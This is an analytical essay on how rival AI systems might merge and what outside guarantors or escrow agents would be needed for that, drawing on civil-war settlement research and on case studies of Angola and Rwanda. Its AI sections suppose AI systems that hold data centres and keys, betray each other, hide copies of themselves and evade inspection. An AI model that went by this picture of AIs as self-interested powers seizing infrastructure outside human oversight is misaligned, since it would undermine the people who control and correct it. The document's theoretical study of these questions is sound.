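# Outside guarantors and escrow agents for mergers between rival AI systems

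## What merging AI systems would need an outsider for

In a merger of AI systems, two or more systems with different goals would hand their resources to one system that pursues an agreed compromise between those goals. No rival AI systems have yet merged, and the idea comes from theorists. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post from July 2008, is an early statement of it. Dai, a cryptographer, started from two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of this, but must spend money for as long as the company lasts to keep managers and staff working in the owners' interest.

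Dai suggested that two AIs could escape that lasting burden as well. They would build a third AI whose utility function (the score by which it ranks outcomes) is a weighted average of their own, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each would only have to check the new AI while it was being built. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

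Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on *values handshakes*, imagines an AI that wants paperclips meeting one that wants thumbtacks. War would waste resources, might wipe out either side, and could leave the winner too weak to face a third party. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, the political scientist James Fearon similarly argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a bargain that reflects their odds of winning to war. The AIs could strike such a bargain by signing a treaty to divide the territory, but Alexander's alternative is a merger. If both AIs put the odds at 60 to 40, they rewrite themselves as a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in that proportion. The successor can use each resource for the product that resource suits, and it meets outside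 threats as one power.

Merging is not always better than staying separate. Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes two AIs, one that values only outcomes in which at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips and another that values only outcomes in which at least 60 percent becomes staples. A successor that maximised the sum of their scores would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the worse odds would refuse to join. It would agree only to a merger that gave it close to an even chance.

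Differing beliefs also complicate a merger. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied machines with two owners and looked for policies that nobody could improve for one owner without hurting the other. Such a policy must judge each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs, and must shift priority over time towards the owner whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Anyone who certifies a successor on the parties' behalf would therefore have to check more than a pair of fixed weights on their interests. Critch also warned that parties who find the bargaining too difficult will probably fall back on separate, competing systems.

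Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing that if AIs can merge easily, they will have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. This assumes they can complete the handover.

### The vulnerable period

Suppose two AIs, A and B, each run in their own data centres, hold the cryptographic keys that control the machines there, and keep the other out. They agree on a compromise and build a successor, C, at a site that both can inspect. C controls nothing at first. To put it in charge, A and B each have to give C their keys and stop defending their own machines.

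Suppose A hands over its keys at noon and the merged system, C, needs an hour to take control of A's data centres and secure them. That hour is A's vulnerable period, when A has given up the means to defend itself and C cannot yet protect it. B also promised to hand over its keys at noon, but it can keep them, break into A's data centres and end the day controlling A's data centres as well as its own. Breaking the agreement to gain at the other party's expense is called defection.

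A and B could reduce the risk without an outsider. They could program C to act for A alone if B's keys fail to arrive, so B would gain less by withholding them. But C can act for A only with machines it already controls, and B attacks before C controls them. A and B could also hand over their assets gradually, such as one rack of servers at a time, so that neither side risks much at any step. This works badly for assets that can't be divided, such as a master key, and a side that has given away most of its machines may be unable to defend the rest.

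Inspection can also miss things. B might have hidden a copy of itself in a rented data centre before anyone came to look. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a December 2020 review of how advanced AIs might bind themselves, points out that even an AI that has made itself easy to read could have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. The review also gives a reason to doubt that AIs built with current methods could read one another well, which is that they may be as opaque as human brains. One commenter replied that examining a large neural network may turn out to be easier than disguising its intentions. If two AIs could read each other reliably, they would have less need for an outsider, at least as an inspector.

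In 2008, Dai suggested that a trusted third party might verify and enforce an agreement between minds that can rewrite their own goals but cannot merge. Dai then asked who could fill that role once only two groups remained.

### Four jobs and three roles

An outsider could do any of four jobs for A and B:

- verify that C's program pursues the agreed compromise, that the keys work and, as far as anyone can tell, that neither side has kept a copy;
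- hold both sets of keys, so that neither side can use them in the meantime;
- release the keys to C when an agreed event has occurred, or return them if a deadline passes first;
- punish a side that defects, for instance by cutting off its electricity or keeping its bond, a deposit of value that it forfeits if it breaks its word.

The event that triggers the handover is called the release condition, and the outsider has to be able to check it. A signed message from C in every data centre on an agreed list leaves much less room for argument than "C is in charge".

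A mediator does none of these jobs. It might help A and B settle on 60-40 and then leave, but B would still face the same temptation at noon. An escrow agent holds what the parties hand over and releases it only when stated conditions are met, so it or someone else must be able to verify those conditions. A guarantor promises to protect the parties or to punish whoever breaks the agreement. While safekeeping may be enough for an escrow agent, a guarantor needs the strength to hurt a party that may have just doubled its holdings.

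*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* distinguishes an overseer that only verifies commitments from one that punishes defectors. It predicts that AIs with unusual preferences will accept the verifier more readily, because they need only believe that voluntary promises will benefit them on balance. Punishment could also make extortion easier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to make credible promises may bring the ability to make credible threats. The 2020 review treats this as less of a concern when a commitment needs outside verification, since the target of a threat has little reason to help prove that the threat is real.

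### How reliable the outsider has to be

A small model gives a sense of the demands on an outsider. Both sides face the same four payoffs, and the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such payoffs for AI systems:

| Outcome for one side | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The two stay separate | s | 40 |
| They merge as agreed | m | 50 |
| It betrays the other | t | 90 |
| The other betrays it | v | 0 |

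If mutual betrayal leaves both sides separate, the merger is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that better information cannot solve this dilemma, because the players already know everything relevant. A binding promise to cooperate if the other side does would solve it.

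Now add a guarantor that catches a betrayal with probability p and then inflicts a loss L. A side that betrays can expect t − pL, while a side that keeps its word gets m. Betrayal stops paying when

pL ≥ t − m.

With the numbers above, pL must be at least 40, so a guarantor that catches four betrayals in five (p = 0.8) has to inflict a loss of at least 50. A side has only 40 while it stays separate, so its bond would be too small even if it deposited everything. The guarantor would also have to take back some of the winnings from the betrayer, which by then runs both sets of data centres.

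Deterring B is only half of the problem, because A must also be willing to join. If A puts the chance of betrayal at q, it expects (1 − q)m + qv from the merger and s from staying out. It joins only when

q ≤ (m − s)/(m − v).

Here that is 10/50, so A can accept a risk of up to 20 percent. The limit depends heavily on how well A does alone. If s is 48 instead of 40, the limit falls to 2/50, or 4 percent. A would then refuse a plan that is 95 percent safe, because the plan is worth only 47.5 to it. Rivals that already coexist tolerably well would therefore need a far more dependable outsider than rivals that expect a ruinous war.

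The two conditions interact because A does not know exactly what B stands to gain. Suppose the guarantor has set L at 50, but A sees a 5 percent chance that B has a hidden weapon that would raise t to 110. With that weapon, B would betray, because deterring it would take a pL of 60 and the guarantor provides only 40. So q is at least 5 percent. A accepts that risk if s is 40 but not if s is 48. The chance that the guarantor makes a mistake or takes a bribe also adds to q.

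Custody changes the payoffs directly. If an escrow agent can return most of what a betrayed side gave up, v might rise from 0 to 35. A side with s at 48 could then tolerate a risk of about 13 percent and would accept the plan it had refused. If custody also keeps B away from most of A's machines, t might drop from 90 to 55, and the pL needed for deterrence from 40 to 5. On these assumptions, a good escrow agent makes up for a fairly weak guarantor. Verification helps by raising p and exposing the hidden weapon before noon.

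### Who could do it

The outsider could be a human institution, trusted hardware or a neutral AI system. Courts, banks and governments already enforce promises between parties that distrust each other, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents could use human arrangements such as escrow payments and legal contracts. But it also says that agents built on language models may not respond reliably to legal threats. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators and cancellation periods for high-value deals between agents, so that a victim can contest or unwind an exploited agreement. That process runs at human speed, however, and in the example B needs less than an hour. Courts also can't reverse some losses. If B erases A and every copy of it, no court can return the data centres to A.

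With trusted hardware, a machine that neither side can tamper with would do the job. The usual form is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The chip can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that shows outsiders which program is running inside. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes an attested program that holds money in escrow, pays it out when an AI agent supplies a machine-checked proof that the job is done, and refunds it at the deadline. The design covers one agent under one contract. For a merger, the program would have to hold control of whole data centres, and its release condition would depend on physical facts, such as who can reach the power supply. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* identifies the same weakness in smart contracts, which are agreements that run as programs on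 a blockchain. They cannot act on facts about the physical world without a reliable digital source for those facts.

A neutral AI could work as fast as the parties and perhaps understand them better than any human inspector. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a possible arbitrator with far more computing power than the AIs it judges. AI laboratories might set it up, or the AIs might build it together while monitoring one another, as rival AIs do in the Consensus-1 scenario. The review leaves open how large the advantage would have to be, noting that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, though the human brain is vastly larger. Such an arbitrator would be expensive and would have to grow as the parties did.

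None of the candidates has a record in AI mergers, because there have been none. In early 2025 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* described agents with powers of commitment as not yet widespread. Designs like that of Ciliberto and colleagues show how an outsider might work, but rivals have not yet relied on one for their survival. Evidence of that kind comes from civil wars, where factions often have to disarm before a new government can protect them. The political scientist Barbara Walter found that their settlements seldom held unless an outsider guaranteed them. The comparison is weakest on verification. An army takes days to reassemble and observers can count its rifles, but B could copy its keys, or itself, in minutes and leave the originals where the inspectors expect to find them.

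## Civil-war settlements since 1940, with and without outside guarantees

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. Most civil wars ended when one side destroyed the other, drove it out or made it surrender. Walter (1997) argued in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that enemies in a civil war can often agree on terms but cannot trust each other to carry them out. Of the 41 civil wars in her study, 17 reached formal negotiations, and in all but one of those the parties drafted at least a ceasefire.

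### Why a peace treaty exposes the parties

When two states make peace, each keeps its army behind its own border and can add buffer zones, allies and inspections. If one side cheats, the war restarts with both sides about as strong as before, so states can risk signing treaties with enemies they distrust.

To make peace after a civil war, the government and the rebels have to share one country and one army, so they must disband or combine their forces and give up the regions and industries they hold. Those forces were each side's only means of punishing a breach, so a side that complies with the treaty loses the power to enforce it when no new court, police force or army can do so instead. That side is then vulnerable for a period, much as A is after it hands over its keys.

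Walter concluded from this that even a sincere promise to respect the treaty is hard to believe, because everyone can see what the side making it would gain by attacking. She also concluded that each side becomes so anxious that it may treat a trivial violation as the start of an attack.

She doubted that disarming in stages could work. However small the steps are, each side eventually passes a point after which it cannot defend itself alone, and an opponent that intends to cheat can wait for that point. Since both sides know this, they refuse to start, or they stop at the first sign of default. She thought even a plan that was 95 percent safe could fail to persuade groups that face annihilation. In the payoff example, A also refused a plan that safe when it did well alone (s = 48). New institutions do little to reassure either side during the transition, because they are untested and their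 first staff are former officials and rebels who may still be loyal to their old side.

### What makes a guarantor credible

An outsider can change the calculation by protecting both sides until a new government and army exist. The parties must also believe the outsider's promise, and Walter set three conditions for that:

- The guarantor has an interest of its own in keeping the promise, such as an alliance, investments or old colonial ties.
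- It is willing to use force and has enough to punish whichever side breaks the treaty. Ethiopia, for example, dwarfed Sudan.
- It shows its resolve in advance. It can station enough troops to deter an attack, as Syria did in Lebanon, or a smaller force that serves as a trip wire because an attack on it would draw in the rest, as Britain did in Zimbabwe.

An outside guarantor does not have to be neutral. White Rhodesians thought Britain favoured them, which seems to have made them more confident that they would survive the transfer of power in what became Zimbabwe. Robert Mugabe, who led the African rebels, cared most about who controlled the army. He said he would rather the rebels had the army and the white leader, Ian Smith, had every seat in parliament than have a parliamentary majority while Smith controlled the army. The rebels signed the 1979 settlement only after Britain agreed to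 send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them in the country until the new government was in place.

She expected groups of states to make less credible guarantors than single states, because any member's hesitation would alarm the parties. She also expected unarmed observers to achieve little.

### The record from 1940 to 1990

The study included only wars that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths a year within a recognised border, involved the national government, and in which both sides resisted effectively. A settlement counted as a success if all the combatants had bargained over it, the opposition survived as an organised party, and the war stopped for at least five years.

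Walter graded the guarantees by strength. A weak guarantee was a public promise by the guarantor's leader or envoy to intervene if the treaty broke down. A moderate guarantee required at least 500 soldiers in the country before the parties began to carry out the treaty, and a strong one required at least 10,000.

Six settlements had an outside guarantee, and all six succeeded: Lebanon in 1958 and 1976, the Dominican Republic in 1965, Sudan in 1972, Zimbabwe in 1979 and Nicaragua in 1989. Only two of the 35 wars without a guarantee ended in a lasting settlement. But in 24 of those 35 wars the parties never negotiated seriously, so there was no agreement to guarantee. The 17 wars with negotiations make a fairer comparison. Among these, all six with a guarantee ended in a lasting settlement, compared with two of the 11 without one. If guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six guaranteed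 settlements would be among the eight successes is about 1 in 440.

Other explanations did worse. Long and deadly wars were more likely to end in a settlement, but once talks began, neither a war's length nor its death toll predicted whether they would succeed. Mediators took part in only half of the successful settlements. Ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others. Military stalemate did help, perhaps because evenly matched sides have less to fear from a surprise attack.

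The two unguaranteed successes were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. The rivals in both countries had no organised armies to disband. Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives had fought through small bands of armed peasants while the national army stayed largely out of it. Yemen's royalists had to bargain with tribal sheikhs for fighters before every sizeable operation. Once the leaders had settled, they bought the loyalty of the Colombian generals or the Yemeni tribes, and neither side could surprise the other. Colombia's two parties also divided political posts equally and took turns in the presidency. Walter's explanation is that both settlements held because they had no vulnerable period. This fits the theory, but she offered it after seeing which cases did not match her prediction.

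Settlements with weak outside guarantees tended to include detailed power-sharing. In Sudan, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie gave little more than his word that returning rebels would be safe, and the settlement gave the south its own government, tax revenue and half the places in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 agreement offered little beyond a four-member coalition cabinet, but 14,000 American troops backed it. Nicaragua's settlement fell in between, with support from 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 armed Venezuelan paratroopers. The Contra rebels received zones that they could police themselves, and the defeated Sandinista government's army chief, Humberto Ortega, kept his command.

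A side that keeps soldiers, territory or a veto needs an outside guarantor less, but power-sharing alone was rarely enough. Nigeria's government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, public jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas, but without a guarantor the two sides never reached a settlement.

### How far to trust six out of six

Six cases are very few. Even if one guaranteed settlement in five failed, six in a row would succeed about a quarter of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 20 percent, which is A's limit in the payoff example when s is 40, would take 14 successes in a row at the usual 5 percent significance level. Ruling out 4 percent, the limit when s is 48, would take 74.

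The five-year test is also lenient. The political scientist Fortna pointed out in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace* (2004) that Sudan's peace collapsed in 1983, after eleven years. Historians usually date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990, which makes the 1976 agreement a doubtful success.

Walter explained in a footnote to her article that she counted massive ground forces as a guarantee if they brought peace to a country otherwise at war, so a huge force that failed to bring peace would not have appeared in her figures as a failed guarantee. This problem affects the two Lebanese cases, which were the only strong guarantees. She acknowledged that forces on this scale blur the line between a negotiated settlement and one that an outsider imposes.

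Whether Chad's settlement counts as guaranteed depends on the definition. Its 1979 accord came with a promise of peacekeepers from Guinea, Benin and Congo, but they did not arrive on schedule and the new government broke down within months. Walter counts Chad as having no guarantee, which makes sense for testing whether protection works once it arrives. But a faction deciding whether to disarm has only the promise to go on, and from its point of view Chad's guarantee failed.

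| How to count the negotiated wars | Settlements that lasted, with a guarantee | Settlements that lasted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's count | 6 of 6 | 2 of 11 |
| Leaving out both Lebanese cases | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Counting Chad as guaranteed | 6 of 7 | 2 of 10 |
| Making both changes | 4 of 5 | 2 of 10 |

The gap remains large in every version, but the perfect record does not.

Guarantors also choose which settlements to back. After Uganda's factions signed an accord in December 1985, Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and the parties never carried out the terms. Perhaps the two countries declined because they expected the accord to fail. If outsiders back only promising settlements, guaranteed settlements will succeed more often even if the guarantees have no effect.

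Walter tested for this by repeating the analysis on the 17 negotiated wars alone and by reading the record of each successful negotiation. If guarantees made no difference, the parties should have signed as soon as they had resolved their political disputes. In many cases they settled politics and economics first, then held out over security. This is good evidence that they cared about having a guarantor, but outsiders may still have picked the easier cases among the 17.

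Walter's 2002 book *Committing to Peace* extended the study to 1992 and divided the path to peace into three decisions: whether to negotiate, whether to compromise and whether to carry out the terms. The division is useful because a cause can matter at one stage and not another. In the earlier data, costly wars led the parties to negotiate but did not help them reach a lasting settlement.

### Peacekeeping after 1989

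Fortna addressed the problem of selection directly. She studied 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars since the Second World War. War resumed after 42 percent of those without peacekeepers and 39 percent of those with them. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that peacekeepers hardly matter.

But peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases. The UN seldom sends them where one side has won outright, and peace usually lasts longer after such a victory. They are no more likely to go where the parties have signed a formal treaty than where they haven't. Fortna compared this to medicine, where sicker patients receive more treatment, so a fair test has to account for how ill the patients were.

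She therefore estimated how peacekeeping changes the hazard, which is the risk that war resumes at a given moment if peace has held until then. She controlled for who had won, whether there was a treaty, how long and deadly the war had been, the country's level of development, the size of its army and several other factors. After the Cold War, the hazard was almost 70 percent lower while peacekeepers were present, and 84 percent lower when the estimate also attributed to them the peace that lasted after they left. For the whole period since 1947, the hazard was about 30 percent lower while peacekeepers were present, a difference that could be due to chance.

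The post-Cold War estimates rest on only 51 cases, and the method can correct only for measured differences. If peacekeepers went where leaders privately wanted peace, Fortna's controls would not account for that.

Her later book examined 60 civil wars that reached a ceasefire between 1989 and 2000, about half of which received UN peacekeepers. *Pay for Peace* (Craig, 2007) reports her finding that peacekeepers reduced the chance of renewed fighting within five years by 50 to 80 percent. *Costly Concessions* (Palik, 2025) cites research that half of civil wars recur within five years. If half of all ceasefires would fail without peacekeepers, that reduction would leave a risk of 10 to 25 percent. A would accept most risks in that range with s at 40 and none with s at 48.

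Fortna and Walter disagree about how much force matters. After the Cold War, observer missions, which are small and usually unarmed, were associated with a drop of about 80 percent in the hazard of renewed war. Missions with a mandate to impose peace were associated with a drop of just under half. These differences are uncertain because there were only seven observer missions, but they don't support the view that unarmed peacekeepers are useless.

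In Legatis's interview *Q&A* (2011), Fortna explained that peacekeepers change what each side can gain or lose by fighting and ease its fears about the other side's intentions. An unarmed observer can also ease those fears, and money can change some of the incentives. In Mozambique, the UN paid rebel leaders not to return to war, and everyone knew the payments would stop if fighting resumed. In the payoff example, such payments raise m, the value of keeping the agreement, so a smaller punishment is enough to deter betrayal.

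The two scholars also asked different questions. Fortna began with ceasefires already in effect, while Walter asked whether enemies would reach a settlement that required them to disarm. Observers may be enough to calm two sides that are still armed, but may be less useful to a side that has disarmed.

In their review *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020; in print 2021) found a strong link between peacekeepers and peace across numerous studies, despite well-known problems with the research. They urged their colleagues to stop asking whether peacekeeping works and study how, when and why it does.

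Maekawa, Arı and Gizelis (2019), in *UN involvement and civil war peace agreement implementation*, studied what happened after the signing of agreements from 1989 to 2010. They distinguished voluntary defection, in which a party chooses to break its word, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot deliver what it promised. They expected parties to carry out less of an agreement when the balance of power shifted or voting polarised the country, and found that large UN missions were better able to keep implementation going.

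### Recent evidence and a shrinking guarantor

Palik found that only 78 of 292 peace agreements concluded between 1975 and 2021 provided for a full programme to disarm fighters, disband their units and return them to civilian life. Third parties had a role in 62 percent of those provisions. In the rest, the factions agreed to disarm without any outside involvement.

Outsiders can also help without threatening anyone. The researcher Madhav Joshi followed 578 commitments in Colombia's 2016 accord with the FARC rebels until April 2023. Stowe's *International partners boost peace agreement success, Notre Dame study finds* reports that the parties carried out more of these commitments where international partners were involved, especially where that involvement was deep. Joshi's explanation is that foreign attention makes it damaging for leaders to be seen breaking their word. Iván Duque won the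 presidency in 2018 by campaigning against the accord, but Joshi thinks international involvement kept him from abandoning it. This is one country, and a leader who cared less about foreign opinion might have acted differently.

A broader comparison is less encouraging. Kumek, Duran and Çiçek (2026), in *Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict*, examined 34 comprehensive agreements from 1989 to 2012 and counted the years of armed conflict in the 15 years after each. They found that no single condition, including international assistance, was necessary for peace. By their scores, lasting peace followed 12 of the 24 agreements with strong international assistance and 5 of the 10 without it, including South Africa's in 1993 and Bangladesh's in 1997. The failures include agreements in Angola and Rwanda that outsiders had backed.

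These figures do not refute Walter. An agreement was counted as having strong assistance if its text provided for at least two of monitoring, peacekeeping and general aid or advice, so it could qualify without anyone promising to use force to uphold it. The raw count is also not adjusted for how hard each conflict was to settle. Kumek and colleagues looked at combinations of factors and found that power-sharing with international assistance generally led to peace where the parties also carried out most of the agreement. This is only a partial explanation, because a guarantor most needs to influence whether the parties carry out the agreement.

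The UN, the world's main supplier of peacekeepers, is cutting back. Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn (2026), in *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025*, counted 78,633 people serving in international peace operations in December 2025, 49 percent fewer than in December 2016 and the lowest December figure since at least 2000. The cuts in 2025 happened mainly because governments paid the UN late or not at all. UN operations began their budget year in July 2025 with a shortfall of $2 billion and had to reduce their troops and police by about a quarter. According to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, the General Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion in July 2026. It had approved about $5.38 billion the year before.

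In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Assembly that missions are increasingly used to contain violence instead of helping to carry out agreements, according to Global Issues' *UN peace operations work to create, preserve peace* (2026). In his review, Guterres also warned that comprehensive peace agreements have become less common.

Even a mission in place can leave before its work is done. In August 2025 the Security Council voted to end the mandate of its force in Lebanon on 31 December 2026. Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn describe how the United States had wanted an earlier exit, while other members wanted the date to depend on conditions on the ground. Walter found that fighting soon resumed when outside forces left Laos and Vietnam after the settlements of the 1970s. Anyone who disarms under an outsider's protection therefore needs to know who pays for that protection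 and who can end it.

Having fewer outside guarantors does not necessarily lead to more war. Wagner (2026), in *Conflict Resolution in the Age of Disengagement*, points out that most civil wars end without a comprehensive, internationally brokered agreement. In many, violence declines, the front lines settle and the armed groups remain. Nearly half of these informal endings are not followed by another civil war, and when war does return, it is often after a decade or more of peace. Wagner argues that such arrangements survive because both sides prefer restraint to another war, and that they need no outside guarantor if the balance of power is enough to sustain them.

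This weakens the claim that peace requires a guarantor, but it fits Walter's account of why disarmament is dangerous. Rivals who keep their weapons never enter the vulnerable period, but they give up the benefits of a single state and a single army.

### What carries over to AI systems

An AI that hands over its keys has the same basic problem as a rebel group that disarms, since both give up their means of punishing a breach. Walter's objection to gradual disarmament applies equally to handing over servers one rack at a time.

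Walter's conditions for a credible guarantor also make sense for a merger, but the second would be hard to meet. Ethiopia could overpower Sudan, but it is less clear who could overpower one of the strongest AI systems after it had seized its rival's data centres. Speed makes the third condition stricter. Britain's trip wire worked by threatening to bring in more troops later, but a delayed response may be too late if A is vulnerable for only an hour. A guarantor would need to have its means of punishment in place, and have decided to use them if necessary, before A handed over anything.

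A merger could be easier to guarantee than a civil-war settlement in one respect. Civil-war factions survive a settlement and can fight again, as they did in Sudan after eleven years of peace. If A and B hand over everything and neither has hidden a copy, only C remains, and the guarantor can leave once C is secure. However, the disappearance of A and B also leaves less room for power-sharing, which made Haile Selassie's weak promise sufficient in Sudan. A and B could each keep some machines or a temporary veto over C, but they would then lose part of what they hoped to gain by merging.

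Reputation is a weaker restraint when a party has few others left to deal with. Duque still had to deal with foreign governments after the election, but if A and B are the only two powerful systems, B may not need anyone's goodwill after it has taken A's machines.

For two AIs, the equivalent of informal coexistence is to stay separate. Wagner's armed factions illustrate that rivals may reasonably decide not to merge.

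The success rates do not apply to mergers between AI systems, because they describe human armies, over years, with guarantors that were usually much stronger than the parties. After a failed settlement, the betrayed side could also often keep fighting, while a betrayed AI might lose every machine it had.

Zimbabwe's negotiators planned for betrayal by giving both sides a way out. They put many of the rebels' assembly points near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, and they let the white settlers keep the right to British citizenship. For an AI, the equivalent might be a backup copy and enough reserved computing power to run it, both held by an escrow agent that would restore the AI if the merger failed. The AI could not safely be allowed to keep the backup itself, because its rival could not tell it from a copy held back for an attack.

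## Angola and Rwanda: peace agreements whose guarantors were too weak

Walter's count of lasting settlements stopped in 1990. In the next three years, the governments of Angola and Rwanda each agreed to merge its army with a rebel movement's, and the UN sent a mission to each country to help. Both countries went back to war. In Rwanda, extremists from the Hutu majority killed about 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in roughly 100 days.

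Angola had only 350 unarmed observers, too few for even a moderate guarantee by Walter's measure, so the failure of its peace agreement fits her theory. The failure of Rwanda's agreement is harder to explain, because the UN had authorised more than 2,000 troops there.

### Angola: observers without weapons

Angola's government had fought the rebel movement UNITA since independence from Portugal in 1975. President José Eduardo dos Santos and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, signed the Bicesse Accords on 31 May 1991. Both armies were to gather in camps by 1 August and form a single force in time for an election in autumn 1992.

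The UN Security Council's *Peace Accords for Angola* (1991) left the two sides to monitor themselves. Groups with equal numbers from each side checked the ceasefire, and a joint commission ruled on violations by consensus. An accused side could therefore block a ruling, and the matter then passed to a second commission run by the same two sides. UN staff only checked whether the monitoring groups were doing their job. Everyone involved in monitoring travelled unarmed and depended for their safety on whichever side controlled the area. Each side appointed the commanders of its own camps, who kept control of the weapons there. The monitoring bodies were to disband on election day, shortly before the losing side would learn the result.

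The UN mission, UNAVEM II, had up to 350 military observers for Angola, a country more than twice the size of France. They worked at about 46 camps and at several ports, airports and border posts, according to the United Nations' *UNAVEM's Mandate Adjusted*. With the parties' consent, they also led the count of troops and weapons in the camps.

The observers could therefore see that the plan was failing. By 2 September 1992, four weeks before the vote, the government had demobilized 54,737 soldiers, or 45 percent, and UNITA 7,257, or 24 percent, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization*, which draws on the UN Secretary-General's reports. A month earlier, 85 percent of UNITA's troops had been in the camps, so most of its army was still together under its own officers. Peace Accords Matrix's *Detailed Timeline* records that only 19 percent of the new joint army had assembled by 2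 September. The Independent (1992) reported that just 8,800 of a planned 50,000 soldiers would finish training by the end of the month.

Each side also suspected the other of holding forces back. *Restless Armies Threaten Progress*, published in The Christian Science Monitor days before the election, reported that the government accused UNITA of stockpiling weapons near the camps, and that UNITA accused the government of disguising a new army as riot police. Margaret Anstee, the head of the UN mission, called the delays in demobilizing and in forming the new army the main cause of instability. The vote went ahead anyway on 29 and 30 September, after both sides declared their old armies dissolved.

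Dos Santos won 49.57 percent of the presidential vote and Savimbi 40.07 percent, so a second round was required. UNITA alleged massive fraud, but investigators found no conclusive evidence of it, and Anstee judged the election generally free and fair. In early October UNITA's generals left the new army. By 7 October the government had demobilized about 80 percent of its soldiers. UNITA had demobilized a much smaller share, and the soldiers it had discharged were taking up arms again. UNITA then began to seize towns, and heavy fighting broke out in the capital on 31 October.

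The UN had to evacuate 45 of its 67 sites. The mission's authorised strength fell to 75 observers in January 1993 and 50 in June, according to UN Peacekeeping. *Angola*, a later review of the peace process, cites a UN estimate that war, hunger and disease were killing 1,000 people a day in mid-1993.

Of the four jobs an outsider might do, verification went best. The observers may have missed hidden weapons, but they knew and reported that most of UNITA's army remained. Custody failed because no outsider held the weapons. The release condition was badly chosen because power would pass to the election's winner on a fixed date, whether or not the armies had disbanded. Punishment came late. The Security Council did not impose an arms and fuel embargo on UNITA until September 1993, almost a year after UNITA returned to war. The mission lacked force by design, but holding the election on time was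 a failure of will.

In Mozambique, whose civil war ended in October 1992, the UN tried to avoid the same mistake. It planned to deploy troops and to allow no election until the armies had demobilized (Peace Accords Matrix, *Demobilization* page for Mozambique). *Designing Transitions from Civil War* (Walter 1999) reports that about 6,000 peacekeepers stayed through the October 1994 election and that peace held, although neither side had fully disarmed by the time of the vote. The rebels were promised half the places in a 30,000-strong army and kept control of their home regions, so they depended less on the UN than a disarmed party would have.

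After the war resumed, UNITA refused to start demobilizing until 12,000 UN peacekeepers were in place, about 34 times the number of observers it had accepted in 1991. Walter took this as evidence that the rebels feared being tricked once they had disarmed. That may be right, but UNITA itself had broken the previous agreement, and a faction that wants to keep fighting can also stall by demanding more troops than anyone is likely to send.

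### Rwanda: a force that could not act

Rwanda's government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a largely Tutsi rebel movement, signed the Arusha Accords on 4 August 1993. They agreed to share power in a 22-month transitional government and merge their armies. A neutral international force would guarantee security throughout the country, help find illegal weapons and supervise the discharge of soldiers who had no place in the new army. The timetable depended on the force arriving in about a month, although UN officials had already told the parties that this was unrealistic.

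In 1999 an independent inquiry for the United Nations, led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, traced how the force shrank before it arrived. The team that surveyed Rwanda estimated that the force would need 4,500 troops. The United States suggested a symbolic 100, and France thought 1,000 would be enough. UN officials expected the Security Council to reject the full number, so they asked for 2,548. The Council approved that number on 5 October 1993, creating the mission, UNAMIR, but removed the task of helping to recover weapons. UNAMIR could only contribute to security in the capital, Kigali, within a weapons-free area that the parties themselves were to establish. It received eight of the 22 armoured vehicles it had requested, only five of which were roadworthy.

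Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded UNAMIR, sent draft rules to UN headquarters in November 1993. They would have let his troops use force to stop executions and attacks on refugees, but headquarters never formally replied.

On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled headquarters with information from a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, a militia linked to the president's party. The informant said the militia had 1,700 trained men in Kigali. He said he had been ordered to register the city's Tutsi, and he suspected this was so that the militia could exterminate them. He also described a plan to provoke Belgian peacekeepers and kill some, so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the strongest in the force. He offered to show the UN a cache of at least 135 weapons.

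Dallaire intended to raid the militia's arms caches within 36 hours, but headquarters forbade it as beyond UNAMIR's mandate and told him to take the matter to President Juvénal Habyarimana. Habyarimana denied knowing about the militia's activities and promised to investigate, but never reported back. The head of his party reportedly responded by speeding up the distribution of weapons. In February, Dallaire again asked for permission to act against the caches, without success. The United Nations inquiry accepted headquarters' reading of the mandate, but said officials should have told the Security Council that the mandate was dangerously weak.

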